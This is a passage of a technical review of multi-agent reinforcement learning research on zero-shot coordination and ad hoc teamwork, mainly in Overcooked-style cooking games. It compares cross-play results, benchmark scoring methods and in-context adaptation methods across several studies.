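Gessler and colleagues built a game in which agents fail with strangers although they have nothing to agree on. It is a variant of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice signals by pressing one of $N$ buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one for each animal. If Alice presses button $a$, numbered from 0, the bulb that lights up is number

$$2a + b, \qquad b = 0 \text{ for a cat and } 1 \text{ for a dog}.$$

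Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. An even number always means a cat and an odd number a dog, whichever button Alice presses. This rule therefore works with every possible Alice, and Alice cannot make a mistake.

Ten pairs trained by self-play succeeded with their own partners but failed when the partners were swapped. If an Alice settles on button 3, her Bob sees only bulb 6 or 7 light up. When he is paired with an Alice who prefers button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and he hasn't learned what it means. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random earned a perfect score with all ten Alices.

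An Alice who acts at random shows Bob every bulb and does no harm, whereas a random partner in Hanabi soon loses the game. The bulb game proves that a large gap between self-play and cross-play can arise without any conflict of conventions. Its designers built it for this purpose, so it is not evidence of how common such gaps are.

### Starting self-play from other pairs' states

To find out how far the same explanation applies to Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play and ten by a modified version. In the modified version, they paired the ten agents in every combination and saved every tenth state of the games. Each agent then continued with self-play, never training with agents from other runs, but its episodes started from randomly chosen saved states, for example with plates where a different pair had left them. The researchers repeated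 this cycle ten times and kept the total number of training steps the same as in ordinary self-play.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Saved states: self-play | Saved states: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
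| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with partners they had not trained with. In the other three, the saved states raised cross-play scores considerably, for example from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. Some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely in these three kitchens, but no pair of modified agents did.

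Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores comes largely from poor state coverage, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. This explanation fits the result in Forced Coordination, where almost the whole gap disappeared. But 44 of the 104 points remained in Counter Circuit and 71 of the 118 in Coordination Ring. The gap in Coordination Ring stayed large partly because the self-play score also rose, as some agents discovered a faster routine worth about 300 points. Even so, cross-play reached only 74% of self-play there and 76% in Counter Circuit. In both kitchens the cooks can circulate in either direction, and other researchers have found agents that prefer opposite directions, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from conflicting conventions.

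The experiment may also overstate how well the modified agents would do with entirely new partners. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so each agent had practised in situations that its future partners create. Sharing these starting states could also have led the agents to learn similar habits, although they never trained together. Taking the saved states from a separate group of agents would show how much of the improvement depends on this overlap.

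The result suggests that fictitious co-play and E3T may have succeeded mainly by exposing the ego agent to a wider range of states. Fictitious co-play did much better when its partner population included half-trained and untrained copies. The ego agent can learn few useful conventions from these copies, but they leave objects in odd places and block corridors, which gives it practice in unusual states. The random moves of E3T's noisy partner would have a similar effect. The experiments that introduced the two methods did not measure this effect separately.

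The criticism applies mainly to zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense. Gessler and colleagues accept that Overcooked has been a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, because partners that differ in skill and strategy put an agent in many more unfamiliar situations.

### How much the gap depends on training settings

Other researchers have measured very different gaps in the same kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the self-play agents of Kang and colleagues earned 200 with their training partners, almost exactly what Gessler's agents earned, but only 10 in cross-play, compared with 138 for Gessler's. In Cramped Room, their gap was 66 points, compared with 2 for Gessler's agents. All these agents trained by self-play with versions of the same learning algorithm, so the difference must come from implementation details. The size of the gap therefore depends on the training setup as well as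 the kitchen.

Kang and colleagues' results also show how a small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mislead. In Forced Coordination, maximum entropy population-based training had a gap of only 5 points, but it scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. Their own method, state blocking, had a gap of 33 points and scored 160 in cross-play.

The entropy coefficient is one influential setting. Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap in Hanabi by raising it. In Overcooked, they found that cross-play scores could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.50, if the agents always took their most probable action after training. The earlier Overcooked studies they checked had used at most 0.1, and some as little as 0.005.

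*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting very low cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit for self-play "even with high entropy". However, Forkel's team lists it among the studies that used an entropy setting of at most 0.1, far below 0.50.

Gessler's agents trained with a coefficient of 0.04. Agents that act more randomly reach more states, so a higher coefficient might have improved their state coverage even without saved states. No experiment has yet varied the coefficient and the use of saved states separately. Together, these results weaken the common claim that ordinary self-play cannot produce agents that work with strangers. Many of the self-play agents in earlier comparisons were poorly tuned for cross-play, which makes the specialised methods that beat them look better than they are.

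### OvercookedV2: kitchens where one cook knows more

In the original game both cooks see everything, so they don't need to communicate. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make communication necessary. Each cook saw only the cells within two steps of its position, and both started in random places. The kitchen had several ingredients, and a sign that only one cook could see showed which soup to make. A correct delivery earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. Without this penalty, a cook with access to all the equipment could ignore its partner and deliver the two possible soups in turn.

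Hidden information matters only if the recipe varies at random. If every episode began and unfolded the same way, the agents could memorise a fixed sequence of moves and would not need to observe anything.

OvercookedV2 has three families of layouts, each with a simple and a more complex version:

- **Grounded Coordination** turns the cat-and-dog game into a kitchen. The cook who sees the sign can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner. It can also send a free signal, such as an ingredient on the middle counter, but a stranger may not know what this means.
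- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the agents find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can try a signal, see whether the soup was right and use the signal consistently from then on. No fixed code works with every partner, so the agents have to establish one during the episode.
- **Demo Cook** has neither the button nor any feedback on deliveries. The informed cook can show what it wants by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and its partner has to infer the recipe from this.

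The table gives cross-play scores for four training methods. The second column shows what self-play agents earned with their own training partners.

| Layout | Self-play agents with own partner | Self-play | Saved states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | -55 | -17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | -12 | -16 | -9 | 6 |
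| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | -81 | -55 | -3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | -30 | -12 | -11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Many of these teams did worse than two agents that stood still, which would earn 0. A score of -81 means about four more wrong deliveries than right ones. Recordings of the games showed self-play agents relying on private signals, then stalling or repeatedly delivering the wrong soup when a new partner could not interpret them. Saved states helped little in the first two families, which is good evidence that these layouts test more than state coverage.

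In the simple version of Demo Cook, by contrast, saved states tripled the cross-play score and did far better than other-play, so unfamiliar situations again caused much of the failure there. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* later tested its agents in OvercookedV2 only on this layout, so its scores there may partly reflect state coverage. It also centred each agent's view on the agent itself, so that what the agent learned would depend less on fixed positions in the kitchen. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

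Other-play shuffled the names of the two recipe ingredients during training, which rules out codes that treat one ingredient differently from the other. But it permits both "cook the ingredient I put on the counter" and "cook the one I did not put there", because neither rule depends on the ingredients' names. Agents that learned opposite rules would always deliver the wrong soup together. Treutlein and colleagues found the same weakness in the game where players either repeat or switch levers, and it may explain some of the low scores.

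The scores for fictitious co-play are also hard to interpret. The ego agents did poorly even with copies of themselves, earning 22 in the simple Demo Cook layout, so they may not have learned the task properly. Their partner population came from only eight training runs, and Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger one might help. The table also doesn't cover all existing methods, since they did not test off-belief learning. They expect it to do well when the button is available but to struggle when agents must form a protocol during play. Later researchers have used OvercookedV2 to test agents that use the record of play to adapt to their partners.

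### Returns relative to the best response

A benchmark also needs a fair way to combine results from different partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring the ego agent's return as a fraction of the best response's return with the same partner, and *JaxAHT* later adopted this measure.

Suppose two agents each play with a novice, with whom the best response earns 50, and an expert, with whom it earns 300.

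| | With the novice | With the expert | Average return | Average fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 (0.9 of the best) | 180 (0.6) | 112.5 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 20 (0.4 of the best) | 240 (0.8) | 130 | 0.60 |

Agent B has the higher average return, but only because games with the expert involve more points. On average, agent A comes closer to the best return possible with each partner. Which ranking to use depends on the goal. A restaurant that wants to sell as much soup as possible should prefer agent B if novices and experts are equally common, but a designer who wants an agent to adapt well to each partner should prefer agent A.

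Wang and colleagues combine the fractions using an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme results from dominating, but an agent that fails completely with a fifth of its partners could still get a good score. They therefore also recommend reporting the spread of the fractions.

### Test partners that change the ranking

The choice of test partners matters as much as the scale. Wang and colleagues train theirs by adding preferences to the normal reward,

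$$r_w = r + \phi \cdot w,$$

where $\phi$ records events such as picking up an onion and $w$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. The normal reward $r$ stays in the formula so that the partner still wants to deliver soup. A second agent trains alongside each partner to become its best response.

From this pool, they choose partners that call for different responses. Two partners may behave differently and still leave the ego agent with the same job, so including both adds little to the test. For each partner, the researchers list how often its best response triggers each event and compare these lists. With two partners whose lists have similarity $c$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity measure is the determinant

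$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2,$$

which is 0 if both partners need exactly the same response and 1 if the responses have nothing in common. The final set also includes half-trained copies of the chosen partners.

Wang and colleagues then compared the rankings of five methods when paired with these partners, a human proxy, self-play agents and people. The next table gives the rankings for Counter Circuit. HSP trains its ego agent with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE gives extra weight to partners that its population cooperates with poorly.

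| Method | Rank with people | Rank with partners with preferences | Rank with human proxy | Rank with self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy population | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Rank correlation with people** | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

COLE ranked first with self-play test partners but fourth with people. The self-play method ranked last in every test, which raises all the correlations. Without it, the correlation falls to -0.8 for self-play test partners and to 0.2 for the human proxy. In Coordination Ring the rankings agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.9 for both the human proxy and the partners with preferences. These results show that a ranking based on self-play partners may not carry over to people, but five methods in two kitchens are too few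 to show that partners with preferences can generally replace people.

Earlier papers have often used such partners, so their conclusions that one population method beats another are weaker than they appear. But the conclusion that population methods beat plain self-play held up with every kind of partner in these two kitchens. It also held up in a simulated football drill with three attackers, where self-play scored 0.20 of the best response and six other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. Only the lowest and highest of those six had confidence intervals that did not overlap, so the drill gives little basis for ranking them.

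All the methods achieved a smaller fraction of the best response's score with expert partners than with moderate ones. Enlarging the training population also helped less with experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that even large populations contain too few experts with distinct styles. Averaging raw scores could hide this problem, because teams with an expert usually score well.

They also found that the methods' scores hardly differed in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, since even self-play did well there. The differences were much larger in kitchens with several recipes. In Kang's experiments, however, the scores of self-play and fictitious co-play differed by 130 points in Forced Coordination, so whether a kitchen is a useful test also depends on the implementation.

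### A comparison with equal tuning

New methods often look better than old ones partly because researchers tune their own methods more carefully. *JaxAHT*, released in September 2026, made a fairer comparison practical by doing many training runs in parallel on one graphics processor. It completed 300 training runs of LIAM in about two hours, compared with an estimated 202 hours for an older implementation.

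The five tasks were two sizes of a foraging game, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. The researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task, and all 90 possible combinations for fictitious co-play. They chose the best settings using separate validation partners, which appeared in neither the training nor the final test, so that no method gained an advantage from being tuned on the test partners. Methods of the same kind had the same number of training steps. Those that create a partner population had 195 million, including the steps spent creating the partners, and twice as many in Coordination Ring.

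No method won on every task. ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. COLE was often the weakest. Fictitious co-play and TrajeDi, an older method that rewards a population for varied courses of play, were surprisingly competitive with adversarial methods designed to fix their weaknesses. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less carefully. Settings greatly affected every method's score, so a baseline could easily lose to a newer method just because it had not been tuned.

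This weakens the claim that adversarial partners generally produce better ego agents than partners from ordinary self-play with different seeds. Each method had tasks that suited it, however, so the result does not show that the methods are equivalent. The test set included hand-written partners, partners based on human play in some games, and partners trained by self-play, BRDiv and CoMeDi. These trained partners resemble the training partners of some methods in the comparison, which may favour those methods. COLE, for example, did best with self-play partners, perhaps because its own population resembled them.

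### When partner modelling helps

*JaxAHT* also compared plain reinforcement learning with LIAM and MeLIBA, which add an explicit representation of the partner. All three used networks with memory and trained with the same partner populations, one from fictitious co-play and one from CoMeDi.

MeLIBA, LIAM and plain reinforcement learning did about equally well in the foraging games. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two with both populations, and LIAM beat plain reinforcement learning in the Cramped Room layout. In small Hanabi, MeLIBA and LIAM, which both model their partners, scored markedly lower than plain reinforcement learning.

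*JaxAHT* suggests that a representation of the partner helps in Overcooked because the game has roles. The ego agent needs a very different plan for a partner that carries onions than for one that delivers soup, and the representation helps it choose. Where roles matter less, an agent with memory may learn what it needs about its partner without an additional training objective. The objective then adds no new information and can interfere with learning to earn reward.

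This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary roles within a single game. Hanabi also fits the explanation poorly, because the ego agent must interpret a partner that hints colours differently from one that hints ranks, even though neither has a special role. The Hanabi scores might instead be low because it is hard to predict a partner whose actions depend on cards the ego agent cannot fully identify. Whatever the reason, designers can no longer assume that explicit partner modelling won't lower scores.

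### Best responses that were not the best

The normalised scores depend on an estimate of each partner's best response. *JaxAHT* trained one agent with each test partner for 10 million steps, then paired every such agent with every partner and took the highest return found for each partner. In the main comparison, some ego agents got higher returns than this estimated maximum, although they had never played with that partner before.

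An agent that trains with only one difficult partner may earn so little reward at first that it never learns to play well. Agents that have trained with many partners already know the game and can use that knowledge with the difficult one. Experience with other partners therefore helped in the same way as transfer from an easier task.

An estimate that is too low makes the ego agent look better than it is, and the error can change the ranking if it affects some partners more than others. Suppose the highest possible return with the novice in the earlier example is 150 instead of 50. Agent A's average fraction falls from 0.75 to 0.45 and agent B's from 0.60 to 0.47, so B now ranks higher.

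The researchers raised their estimate of the maximum for a partner whenever an ego agent exceeded it. This reduces the error but makes the scale depend on which methods were tested. A stronger agent tested later could raise the maximum for some partners and so lower the other agents' scores. Published fractions of the maximum are therefore comparable only if they use the same estimates.

The same error can also affect training, because ROTATE uses the best response's return to calculate a partner's regret. If the true best response to a partner would earn 200 points but the estimated one earns only 60, an ego agent that earns 40 has an apparent regret of 20 instead of 160. ROTATE may then skip the partner from which the ego agent would have learned most. BRDiv and COLE also rely on estimated best responses. *JaxAHT* recommends checking how sensitive such methods are to this error, and suggests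 starting the estimate from an agent that already cooperates well in general.

Poor state coverage can also distort the choice of test partners. Two partners may seem to need different best responses only because each response fails when the partner's movements change slightly. To check for this, the researchers trained a network to identify each partner from recordings of play with its best response. In Coordination Ring, the recordings formed largely separate groups, which suggests that the partners did behave differently.

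### Separate runs and separate programmers

In the narrow zero-shot problem, designers each write their own version of an agreed algorithm, but almost all cross-play experiments use a single program and change only the random seed. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shortcut gives misleading results.

Researchers made 22 versions of other-play for the card game Yokai, varying such things as the network design, the discount factor and how the learning rate falls. They trained each version eight times. They excluded half of the versions because those agents played too poorly with their own training partners. Among the remaining 11, agents scored an average of 4.89 when paired within the same version and 4.85 when paired across versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

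This result supports the usual method of testing, at least for other-play in Yokai. But one team made all the versions from the same basic program, whereas independent programmers might also disagree about larger questions, such as which symmetries the game has. The result may not carry over to Hanabi either, where Hu and colleagues found signs that different network designs led to different conventions.

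The usual error bars are less trustworthy because researchers often treat overlapping pairings as independent results. Ten training runs give 90 pairs of agents from different runs, counting who plays first, but each run appears in 18 of them, so one weak run lowers 18 results. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pairing, which leaves five independent results from ten runs. They did not do this for their main Hanabi scores, partly because the extra training would have taken too long. A 20-point difference between methods can still be reliable after this correction, but many of the small leads in published cross-play tables may not be.

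## Experiments on adapting to a partner during play

An agent can adapt to a new partner by continuing to train, which changes its network's weights, or by keeping the weights fixed and using the history of play to choose its actions. PLASTIC takes the second approach, with a hand-written rule for updating its belief about the partner's type. In newer methods, a network learns how to use the history.

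Suppose a network controlling a cook has played three rounds with a partner who never picks up a dish. If the network takes those rounds as input and was trained to respond to such partners, it can fetch the dishes itself in the fourth round. Researchers call this in-context learning, after the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in their prompt. When the network chooses actions to earn reward, they call it in-context reinforcement learning.

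### Retraining takes too long

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how quickly Hanabi agents adapt when they continue training with a new partner. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points lost along the way:

$$\sum_t \big(J_{\mathrm{BR}} - J_t\big),$$

where $J_t$ is the pair's score at stage $t$ of the adaptation and $J_{\mathrm{BR}}$ is what a best response would score with the same partner. An agent can keep its regret low by starting well, by improving quickly, or both.

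Off-belief agents coordinate very well with each other, but they scored poorly with agents trained by plain self-play and needed millions of samples to adapt to them. Agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each player treats the others as part of the environment, often adapted just as fast. Agents that scored well at a first meeting therefore did not necessarily learn quickly afterwards. The settings that mattered most were those controlling the variety of the training data, such as the number of parallel games, and the size of each update.

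Retraining was no more practical in Overcooked. *CooT* tested updating an agent's weights during 50 rounds with each new partner in the Coordination Ring layout, and the agent's average score went from 41.1 to 41.3. Higher learning rates gave worse results.

### Imitating a learner or an expert

Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a network on learning histories. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts from scratch with one partner, and the researcher records its episodes from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learns to predict the next action in the record by minimising

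$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ contains the observations, actions and rewards of many earlier steps, including steps from previous episodes. The actions in the record get better over time, so a network that continues the pattern should also get better as it plays. It imitates the process of learning, not just the finished policy.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict what an expert would do. Its input is the current observation $o$ and a collection $C$ of past steps with the partner, and its training loss is

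$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid o, C),$$

where $a^*$ is the action of an expert that has already learned to play with this partner. The same observation can call for different actions. If the pot needs one more onion, the expert might fetch a dish when its partner usually brings onions and fetch the onion when its partner usually serves. The network can predict both actions correctly only if it uses $C$ to work out which partner it has.

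### The ICRL4AHT benchmark

Both methods had done well on single-agent tasks. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them with unfamiliar partners. Their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses OvercookedV2, which includes kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed to require adaptation during play.

The training data for each kitchen came from 80 partners, produced by fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, BRDiv and a variant of BRDiv. A new agent learned to play with each partner for 60 million steps across 1,024 parallel games. Jing and colleagues kept the 128 games that ended with the best combination of high returns and large improvement, which left about 150 million steps of data.

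The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, with five versions of each. Recipe-aware partners look up the recipe when they are unsure of it, and contribute least without help. Territory partners stay mostly in one part of the kitchen. Assembly-line partners specialise in fetching ingredients or serving, or switch between the two. Utility-greedy partners score eight possible jobs at every step and do the most valuable one, so they can run a kitchen almost alone.

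The table gives average returns over six kitchens from the training data, then over all partners in the known kitchens and in two new ones. The last column is for an agent that acts at random.

| Test partner | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | -3.5 | -3.7 | -1.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 | -0.3 | -1.1 |
| Assembly-line | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| **All partners, known kitchens** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
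| **All partners, new kitchens** | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Each agent played 100 episodes with the same partner, but its average return over the last 20 episodes was hardly higher than over the first 20.

One of the new kitchens was a cramped room from the training data with the pot and the serving counter swapped. Utility-greedy partners earned 17.9 points there with the random agent but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT, apparently because the trained agents got in the way more.

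### What score was possible?

A score near zero is hard to interpret without knowing what a good teammate could have earned, and Jing and colleagues do not report best-response returns for the four families. In four of the six known kitchens, AD and DPT both earned exactly 40.0 with utility-greedy partners and exactly 0.0 with recipe-aware and territory partners. The random agent earned 35 to 40 with the utility-greedy partners there. The simplest explanation is that the utility-greedy partners made two soups, worth 20 points each, by themselves and the ego agent contributed nothing.

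The flat curve would be a failure if a skilled teammate could have helped deliver a third soup in the time available. If two was the limit, the agents had no room to improve and the curve should be flat. The agents that produced the training data also ended up at about 40 points, though with different partners.

With the less helpful families, the limit might sometimes be zero. One setting for territory partners makes them block narrow passages, and another makes them pick up items and abandon them on counters. Such programs would probably not count as competent teammates by Stone and colleagues' definition. The limit can be zero even with partners trained to deliver soup. *CooT* reports the best-response return for each of its 55 test partners in Overcooked, and it was zero for three of them.

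One kitchen gives clear evidence of failure, even without an upper limit for comparison. In the wide version of Test-Time Protocol Formation, AD averaged -7.9 and DPT -15.9, while the random agent scored 0.0 with every partner family, so the partners evidently did not lose points on their own. An agent that could learn from its rewards should at least have stopped lowering the score within 100 episodes.

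### Checks on the negative result

The agents may have had too little history. Each recorded learning history covers the first 100 steps of each of 146 episodes, but the standard setting gave the networks only the last 500 steps, or about five episodes, so AD's input covered only a short stretch of gradual improvement. However, Jing and colleagues also tried up to 10,000 steps, which would cover most of a history. In the difficult wide kitchen, when the input grew from 500 to 2,000 steps, AD went from -7.9 to -8.8 and DPT improved from -15.9 to -8.7. Still longer histories added little.

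Larger networks with more training scored slightly higher in known kitchens, but the curves stayed flat. Giving AD its partner's actions as an extra input raised its average score from 8.1 to 9.0 in known kitchens but lowered it from 2.6 to about -0.5 in new ones. Adding recurrent memory changed the results by less than two points in each of four kitchens.

Imitation could also have been the problem, since neither method optimises reward directly. Jing and colleagues therefore trained a network on the same recordings with offline reinforcement learning, which does. The network scored 8.3 in known kitchens and 3.4 in new ones, and it did not improve noticeably during play either.

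Finally, they replaced the hand-written programs with unfamiliar partners trained by reinforcement learning, like those in the training data. Scores were moderately better but still did not improve strongly over the episodes. This check is the most informative because it shows that the hand-written partners' unusual style cannot fully explain the lack of strong improvement.

### Coordination Transformers

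The Coordination Transformer, the model in *CooT*, is closely related to DPT and did adapt. Its training data came from 36 partners, many with hidden preferences such as avoiding dishes, and from a best response trained for each one. The network learns to predict the best response's action from up to five past episodes, the current state and a few recent states. Its record of past episodes is empty when it starts playing with a new partner.

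The test partners had also learned from rewards with hidden preferences, but none had appeared in training. The next table compares the Coordination Transformer with two other methods. One imitates the same best responses without using any history, and the other, HSP, uses reinforcement learning with partners of this kind. "Bothway Coordination" is a version of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach the onions and pots.

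| Kitchen | Imitation without history | HSP | Coordination Transformer | Its fraction of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 0.47 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 29.4 | 46.0 | 0.50 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 134.0 | 129.5 | 0.62 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 55.0 | 101.9 | 0.96 |

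Using history helped most in the kitchen with several recipes. In Bothway Coordination, plain imitation did almost as well as the method that used history, so adaptation explains little of that method's large lead over HSP.

Scores over time are better evidence of adaptation. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the Coordination Transformer clearly adapted early, earning 29.6 in its first episode with a new partner and averaging 41.1 over the first ten. Early adaptation is doubtful in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where it earned 21.3 in the first episode and averaged 22.7 over the first ten, a smaller difference than the usual variation between training runs.

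Shuffling all the steps in the training records also lowered the score in Coordination Ring, from 37.5 to 29.4, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not. Presumably the network learns about a partner from short sequences, such as who steps aside when two cooks meet, that are lost when all the steps are shuffled.

In another test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that had a different preference. The Coordination Transformer needed between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. The slower recoveries are weak evidence that the network detected the change, because its record holds only five episodes, so after five with the new partner it contains nothing from the old one. Recovery within one or two episodes is stronger evidence, but the same behaviour may have suited both partners.

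A version of PLASTIC scored 19.4 in Coordination Ring, about half the Coordination Transformer's score. It also scored below plain imitation without history, which suggests that its library of responses was poorly suited to these partners. In a football drill with two unfamiliar teammates, the Coordination Transformer scored 2.50 goals per episode and plain imitation scored 1.97, but results varied so much between training runs that this lead is uncertain.

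### Recurrent agents that learn their partner's speed

The Coordination Transformer is trained specifically to respond to different partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tests whether an ordinary agent with memory would learn about its partners without that objective. Researchers trained recurrent agents in Overcooked with partners that were fast or slow at two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The recurrent agent had one extra action, which told its partner which job to do.

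To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probe did no better than chance at the start of an episode and became more accurate as play went on. It was most accurate for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. Agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs stored much less about them, even less than agents that had trained with only one partner.

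The agents' decisions also depended on their partner's abilities. This matters because a probe can find information that the agent never uses, so its accuracy alone would be weak evidence. The agents tended to give each partner the job it was faster at, and they delivered more soup than agents that had no memory or had trained with only one partner. Halfway through some episodes, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at the first job with one that was fast at the second. Deliveries fell and then recovered in all three kitchens tested, as the agent moved its new partner to the second job. Half of the agents' training episodes had included such switches.

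In a separate experiment, agents could adapt to a partner they could not see. These "blind" agents observed only their own position, orientation and what they were holding, while their partners prepared ingredients with varying reliability. Those trained with varied partners delivered 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. A blind agent could presumably judge its partner by whether soup was ready when it reached the pot.

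These partners varied little. Training partners waited 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, and test partners waited 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Some test partners could have been identical to training partners, and most of the others fell between them or just outside their range. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to estimate two familiar quantities about a new partner when its decisions depend on them, but not that it could recognise an unfamiliar way of cooking.

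### Choosing between specialists

A single network that trains with many partners may learn a compromise strategy that works moderately well with all of them. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) instead train several specialists and choose between them during play. In psychology, "theory of mind" means working out what others believe and intend.

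Their method first groups the training partners by how well they play together. For two self-play pairs $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B) + J(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^A)}{J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A) + J(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^B)}.$$

If the members of each pair earn 200 when playing together and 60 when the pairs are mixed, the similarity is 0.3. An algorithm groups highly similar partners into clusters, and a separate specialist learns the best response to each cluster.

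Each cluster also gets a network that predicts what a partner from that cluster intends to do next, from a list of 44 possibilities such as picking up an onion from the pile. Another network learns to make these predictions for partners from all clusters. During play, the agent compares the general network's predictions with those of each cluster's network and uses the specialist for the cluster whose predictions match most closely. It begins each episode with a random specialist because it has no evidence about its partner yet.

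Ni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either passes or guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, and then he learns the answer. Alice keeps to her own code for 16 rounds. As the number of training partners grew, a single best-response Bob struggled more, while the method with specialists continued to do well. The game does not require specialists, though, because a Bob who simply remembered what each signal meant could earn about 13 of the 16 points with any one-to-one code. The single Bob's trouble came from his training, since he had all the information he needed.

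In Overcooked, the method matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, it also gained more from a larger population of training partners, over a range of 5 to 75. Both the training and test partners had trained with randomly altered rewards, so this again tests new combinations of familiar preferences. Another method, which updates a Bayesian belief about its partner, chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often but scored lower on average, so agreement with that teammate is an imperfect measure of adaptation.

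### Partners out of view

Recognising a partner is harder when it keeps disappearing from view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PIP. The ego agent has a separate memory that learns to predict where its partner is and what it will do, both in the next few steps and over the longer term. Recordings supply the correct answers during training, but the agent has only its own observations at test time.

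When the partner is out of sight, the location target used in training combines the partner's true position with all the places it could have reached since it was last seen. This teaches the network to spread its prediction more widely the longer the partner stays hidden. The network also passes its uncertainty to the part of the agent that chooses actions.

PIP also improves the training partners, which come from a generative model of recorded behaviour. Two different partners can look the same to an observer who misses the moments when they differ. A "teacher" model therefore learns from the combined views of both agents, and a "student" model with only one view learns to match the teacher's representation of each partner. The student then generates the training partners.

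Yang and colleagues tested PIP in a cooking game called Burrito, where each agent could see only a 7-by-7 area around itself. With 12 unfamiliar partners in an open kitchen, PIP earned 249 points and the next best method earned 166. In a ring-shaped kitchen, PIP earned 126, compared with 77. In a forced-coordination kitchen, it earned 25.4, compared with 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. PIP also scored highest in a restricted-view version of Counter Circuit and in a mining game.

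Most of the gain came from combining the two parts. In the open kitchen, the baseline scored 163. Better training partners alone raised the score to 182, predictions alone raised it to 183, and the two together raised it to 249. Predictions about a partner may help little if the training partners all behave in much the same way. When the researchers switched off the predictions in a trained agent, performance fell most with partners that spent the most time out of view. Yang and colleagues trained agents separately for each kitchen, so the results don't show whether PIP works in new layouts.

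### Why some agents adapted and others did not

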